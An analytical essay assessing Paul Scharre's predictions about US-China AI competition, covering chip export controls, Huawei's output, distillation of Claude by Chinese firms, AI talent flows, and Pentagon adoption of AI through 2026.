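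Scharre's own warning has more support. He said Chinese companies would turn to domestic chip suppliers, and they are doing so. In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping that he was less worried than before about China's lack of advanced chips. CSIS reported that Ren was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed to make China over 70 percent self-sufficient across the semiconductor supply chain by 2028. A year later the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5, a strong coding model built with Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* reported in December 2026 that the new Ascend 950 was already handling substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash.

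China is still a long way from independence in AI chips, because Huawei cannot make enough of them. Phillips-Robins cited estimates that American companies would produce at least 20 times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones in 2025, and at least 50 times in 2026. Huawei did not expect to match Nvidia's H200, released in 2024, until late 2027. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centers had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more power for the same work. Comparing two sites cannot measure the gap between two countries, but the result is consistent with the production estimates.

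Those figures probably understate what Chinese developers can use, since they leave out chips that China stockpiled, smuggled or rented. According to Egan and Sanders, researchers found in late 2024 that Huawei had probably used another company, Sophgo, as a front to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC. Washington was also slow to restrict the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Reports of a planned ban appeared in July 2024, but the ban came only in December, and Lin and Heim thought China had probably stockpiled enough in between to keep its own chip production going for some time.

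Lin and Heim blamed the controls on chipmaking machines for Huawei's low output, and Egan and Sanders based their estimate of Chinese production partly on the shortage of memory. The best evidence that controls work therefore supports restricting what China needs to make chips, which Scharre favored. It is much less useful for judging whether Washington should also have stopped Nvidia from selling finished chips.

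### Why DeepSeek cannot settle the question

DeepSeek built R1 mostly with chips bought before the rules became strict. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had acquired more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, and H800s were legal to buy until October 2023. Export controls stop new purchases, but a buyer keeps the chips it has, which remain useful for years. The buyer falls further behind as competitors upgrade to better ones. R1, released in January 2025, was therefore an early test of the 2023 rules and barely tested the later ones.

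The more basic difficulty is that nobody can observe what China would have built without the controls. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra, a former Biden White House official, argued that China's actual progress should be compared with that, and that the United States would be "in a much tighter race" without them. He has a record to defend, but he is right about the comparison. Without the controls, a Chinese model that trails by seven months might have trailed by two, or not at all.

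The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited by Phillips-Robins, estimated in late 2025 that China would buy more than two million H200s within a year if there were no restrictions. America's lead in installed AI compute would then fall from more than tenfold to between 1.2-fold and fivefold. But the estimate assumes that Beijing would let Chinese companies buy as many as they wanted, which it did not do in 2026.

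A lack of money would have held Chinese companies back even without the export controls. In a comparison of American and Chinese AI strategies, Brookings attributed the Chinese companies' shortage of compute partly to a lack of capital. Alibaba planned to spend more than $53 billion on AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Critics overstate the effect of the controls when they attribute every Chinese success to them, as do supporters who attribute every Chinese shortage to them.

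Scharre's argument also depends on how hard China would have worked to replace American chips if it could still buy them, which nobody can observe. China began trying to replace them well before 2022. Beijing may have refused most H200s because it learned from the controls not to rely on American suppliers, in which case following Scharre's advice would have gained the United States a good deal. But it may never have intended to rely on them for long, and then the United States would have gained little.

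### Selling chips to keep China dependent

The Trump administration's case for selling chips sounds much like Scharre's. Its supporters want to keep Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", a phrase that Egan quoted and disputed in CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025). They argue that if these developers buy from Nvidia, Huawei loses the revenue and customer feedback it needs to improve. In April 2026 Huang called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). An opinion piece in RealClearMarkets (2026) came closer to Scharre when it argued that broad restrictions speed up China's self-sufficiency and called for "selective technological dependence" instead.

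Scharre and the administration wanted China to depend on American chips for different reasons. Scharre wanted Washington to be able to cut off sales later, when it chose. The administration argues that market share is valuable in itself and as a way to weaken Huawei. Phillips-Robins noted that Trump seemed to have got nothing from China in exchange for the H200. He suggested releasing the chips slowly and tying each approval to progress elsewhere, such as shipments of rare earths, which is close to what Scharre had in mind. Scharre's plan also relied on keeping chipmaking machines out of China. Without that restriction, selling chips gives China computing power while it builds replacements.

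They also differ in timing. In 2022 China was buying large quantities of chips that it stood to lose, and it had not yet faced a nationwide ban. By 2026 its companies had been through one and had good reason to expect another.

Egan's objection applies to both versions. She compared an AI chip to a generator, which keeps producing electricity whatever its manufacturer later decides, whereas a utility can cut off the supply. Nvidia's software makes switching inconvenient, but Google trains Gemini on its own chips and Anthropic has moved most of its computing away from Nvidia's. Chinese companies, whose government is pressing them to leave Nvidia, could presumably do the same. *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025), a reply in the Wall Street Journal that CNAS also published, argued that Beijing would not behave like an ordinary customer because it had been trying to replace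 American suppliers for decades.

Egan is right about chips that China already has, but she underrates the threat to stop future sales. AI chips improve so quickly that a company that cannot buy new ones falls behind even if its old ones still run. By her own comparison, renting would give Washington the most control, since the owner of a data center abroad can cut off a customer at once. CNAS's *The Cloud Can Solve America's AI Problems* (2023) called the controls "too blunt", objected that they covered even harmless commercial uses, and proposed the cloud as an answer. The November 2026 rule restricts that kind of access, though the government can still grant licenses for it.

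Scharre's plan is weakest where it separates commercial buyers from military ones. The January 2026 rule was meant to do the same by requiring exporters to certify that no military-linked user would get the chips. Egan and Sanders considered this almost impossible to enforce, because a buyer in China can pass the chips on or let others use them remotely, and Chinese law requires companies to help the security services. They cited a CSET study in which nearly three-quarters of the organizations winning multiple AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian firms with no declared state ownership. If Washington cannot tell the two groups apart, it has to supply both or neither.

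Scharre's colleagues also think an advantage in compute compounds. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) argued that whoever has the most chips can run more experiments, find more efficient methods and then use them on more chips. On that view, denying a rival chips for a year early on is worth more than Scharre allowed, because the rival never gets that year back. But the report conceded part of his case by warning that relying too much on restrictions encourages other countries to build alternative supply chains.

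Defenders of the sales answer that such a lead matters only if it eventually brings a decisive advantage. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) argued that progress had hit a wall, that leading models were becoming interchangeable, and that strict controls therefore deprived American companies of their largest foreign market for little gain. The claim about progress now looks wrong, because the models' research abilities grew quickly during 2026.

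The commercial argument that Huawei will sell to China if Nvidia doesn't does not depend on it. But Huawei could not meet China's demand in 2026, and Beijing still kept most of Nvidia's chips out for the first half of the year. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market therefore depends on Beijing's permission as well as Washington's.

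## How have the claims about data, talent and institutions fared?

Scharre was right that data quality matters more than quantity, though partly for the wrong reasons. His case for recruiting foreign researchers has become stronger since 2022, even as the United States has made it harder for them to come. The Pentagon now adopts AI much faster than he described, but it is less clear that it uses AI better.

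### Data

Scharre claimed that having the right data, and users around the world, matters more than having a large population to collect data from. The debate he joined was mostly about records of people, such as faces, purchases and movements, which China had in abundance. General-purpose language models learn mainly from text. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word across much of the public internet, and a company can collect those pages even if it has no users.

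The public internet is finite and much of the best material is private, so developers make training data. They hire experts to write worked solutions, build simulated software tasks and have their own models produce examples. They can also take examples from someone else's stronger model, which is called distillation.

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by Daniel Remler and Benjamin Hayum, says the stronger model can write new examples, reveal its step-by-step reasoning, remove errors from a training set or grade the answers of the model being trained. Grading becomes more valuable as tasks get harder. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether a large program still works after being translated into another programming language. Distillation also helps companies that are short of chips, because part of the computation runs on the American developer's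 computers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that this came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. Remler and Hayum compared that with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used for the supervised part of R1's training, in which a model imitates good answers. They wrote that even a third of Lambert's total would be larger "by orders of magnitude", but it would be eight to 21 times as large. Anthropic also attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, which at Lambert's rate is less than four billion tokens.

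The later figures are much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, attributes these totals to five Chinese companies:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
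| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders cannot check its attributions. But the US government has made similar accusations. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese developers and said distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy, CyberScoop reported. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation but gave no direct evidence that it was directing it.

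The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. But most of the models they listed as DeepSeek's targets, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, came out after the original V3 and R1, which weakens the criticism. Of the listed models, only versions of GPT-4 could have contributed to either.

None of this shows how much distillation improved the Chinese models. Remler and Hayum explained that measuring the effect would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, so they relied on indirect evidence. Epoch AI had found in limited tests that distillation improved scores on particular benchmarks, and a Fudan University researcher had said that Chinese companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". Remler and Hayum also argued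 that competent companies would not go to this much trouble for nothing. This is good evidence that distillation helps, but it doesn't show how much of the Chinese companies' progress depends on it.

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered the February accusations when TechInformed reported them, and Alibaba did not immediately reply to The Standard about an earlier accusation in June. The exception was a dispute in July over the White House's claim that Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that the company must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS", the time between the two releases (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

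Xian's reply is a good argument against the idea that K3 was mostly a copy of Fable 5. It does not rule out the use of Fable 5 in the last stages of training, or of older Claude models for longer. Anthropic said in September that the campaigns it had traced targeted its Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it mentioned was by Zhipu. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT models.

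China's Commerce Ministry said the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET's translation of the statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, notes that the ministry denied the practice while arguing that companies in both countries commonly do it. In September the ministry called distillation a neutral technique and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext for sanctions (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Chinese officials have a point about the word "theft", since Toner (2026), in Senate testimony, described what American companies had found as a breach of their terms of service, which is a contractual violation.

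The effort Chinese companies make to get this material supports Scharre's emphasis on quality. Lambert's estimate for all three companies in February equals only 1 to 3 percent of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train V3. Cheung (2026) reports in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* that Chinese developers most want reasoning written out step by step, the most expensive ability to build from scratch.

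Scharre's reasons have held up less well. He said that data collected for one use, such as images of faces, transfers poorly to others, but reasoning data transfers well. Anthropic found that distilling a frontier model can improve dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. Scharre also treated data as a resource separate from compute, whereas much of the best training data now comes from models that took enormous amounts of compute to build. Users still matter, as he thought, but for a different reason. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed their customers' conversations into Claude to get the American model's answers to realistic questions.

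### Talent

Scharre argued that America's advantage in talent depends on attracting researchers from abroad, especially China, and that the country should admit more of them. DeepSeek seemed to challenge this because its founder preferred to hire young graduates of Chinese universities.

Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston (2025) tested that impression for the Hoover Institution in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*. They found education and employment records for 201 of the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's five main technical papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, and most of them had returned to China. The study counts everyone on a paper equally, so it cannot show whether the people with foreign experience contributed more than the others. But it is strong evidence that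 a Chinese company can build a leading model with a team trained mostly at home.

Researchers who had already settled in the United States have mostly stayed. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were working at American institutions in 2019 and found in 2025 that 87 still were. That is close to the 90 percent that Scharre gave for people with doctorates. But these researchers had established their careers before the latest changes in visa policy, and the figure does not cover students now deciding where to go.

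US policy since 2025 has mostly gone against Scharre's advice. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students who had links to the Communist Party or studied in critical fields. In August President Trump said 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. In September he imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for a year, on new petitions for H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners. The immigration service later explained that the fee does not apply to students already in the country who change to an H-1B, so it deters companies from recruiting abroad more than from hiring foreign graduates of American universities. Prospective students, who choose a university years before they need a work visa, may still take the uncertainty into account.

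DeepSeek's team weakens the argument that America can use immigration to hold China back by drawing away its best people. China now educates enough good researchers to lose many of them and still staff a leading company. But Scharre's main argument for immigration was that the United States, with far fewer people than China, has to recruit from everywhere, and this becomes more important as Chinese universities improve. DeepSeek also suggests that turning Chinese students away now harms the United States more, because they can find good training and good jobs at home.

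### Institutions

Scharre's last claim was that power goes to whoever uses AI best, and he thought slow procurement and reluctant technology companies were holding the Pentagon back. In the best-known case of reluctance, thousands of Google employees protested in 2018 against the company's work on Project Maven, the military program for analyzing drone video, and Google let the contract lapse. The cancelled JEDI contract was his example of slow procurement.

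Both problems had eased by 2026. In December 2022 the Pentagon replaced JEDI with a contract worth up to $9 billion, split among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. That summer the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. In his AI strategy of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not fully behave as intended.

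Hegseth also wanted contracts to allow any lawful use of a model, which led to a dispute with Anthropic. The company was already supplying the military but refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, while OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work. The argument was over who sets the limits on military use, whereas Google's employees had objected in 2018 to taking part at all. Siddarth's complaint that the book has little on the companies behind the most advanced models applies here.

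Scharre had described the difficulty to 80,000 Hours in December 2025, a month before Hegseth's strategy. He cited Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, who had asked what the United States should do if its rivals handed decisions to machines that chose badly but acted faster. Scharre thought that competition would push armed forces to take people out of some decisions, first in cyberspace, even if commanders were uneasy. But he kept to his book's argument about aircraft carriers, saying that working out the best ways to use a technology matters more than getting it first or having the best version.

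Scharre thought some of the best uses of AI keep people in charge. He thought AI could become better than a soldier at telling whether a man in a dark alley is holding a rifle or a rake, because an army can collect pictures and check the answers. Telling whether a man with a rifle is an enemy is much harder, since civilians in some places carry rifles to guard against thieves. He applied the same reasoning to nuclear warnings. He would not ask an AI system how likely an attack was, because nobody has data on surprise nuclear attacks. But he would consider asking it to argue that the warning was a false alarm, which would give the officers on duty things to check.

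The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 tested whether using AI more means using it better. Maven, which the software company Palantir now supplies, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored and too much reliance on AI. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. If outdated intelligence was the cause, a faster system only meant that American forces acted on the mistake sooner. The number of targets shows that the Pentagon has overcome the slow adoption Scharre described, but not that it is using AI well.

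China is also trying to spread AI quickly beyond its armed forces. Its 2025 "AI Plus" initiative is meant to spread AI across the government and the economy, with a target of over 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, reports that the latest Five-Year Plan makes this a priority and that technology companies have joined in. During the 2026 Lunar New Year holiday, Tencent's chatbot passed 50 million daily users after a giveaway campaign. These figures measure how widely AI is used, which a giveaway can increase without improving anyone's work.

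The Chinese military can call on civilian companies under its military-civil fusion policy, a national priority since 2017. Remler argues that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political room to refuse the party, so a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon could hardly happen there, but he concedes that "practical friction" slows adoption. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* cites a CSET analysis of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, which found that the armed forces were seeking AI, including DeepSeek's models. These requests show what the military wants to buy, but they are weak evidence of how well its officers will use it. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that armed forces never really know what will work until they fight a war, and China has not fought a major one since 1979.
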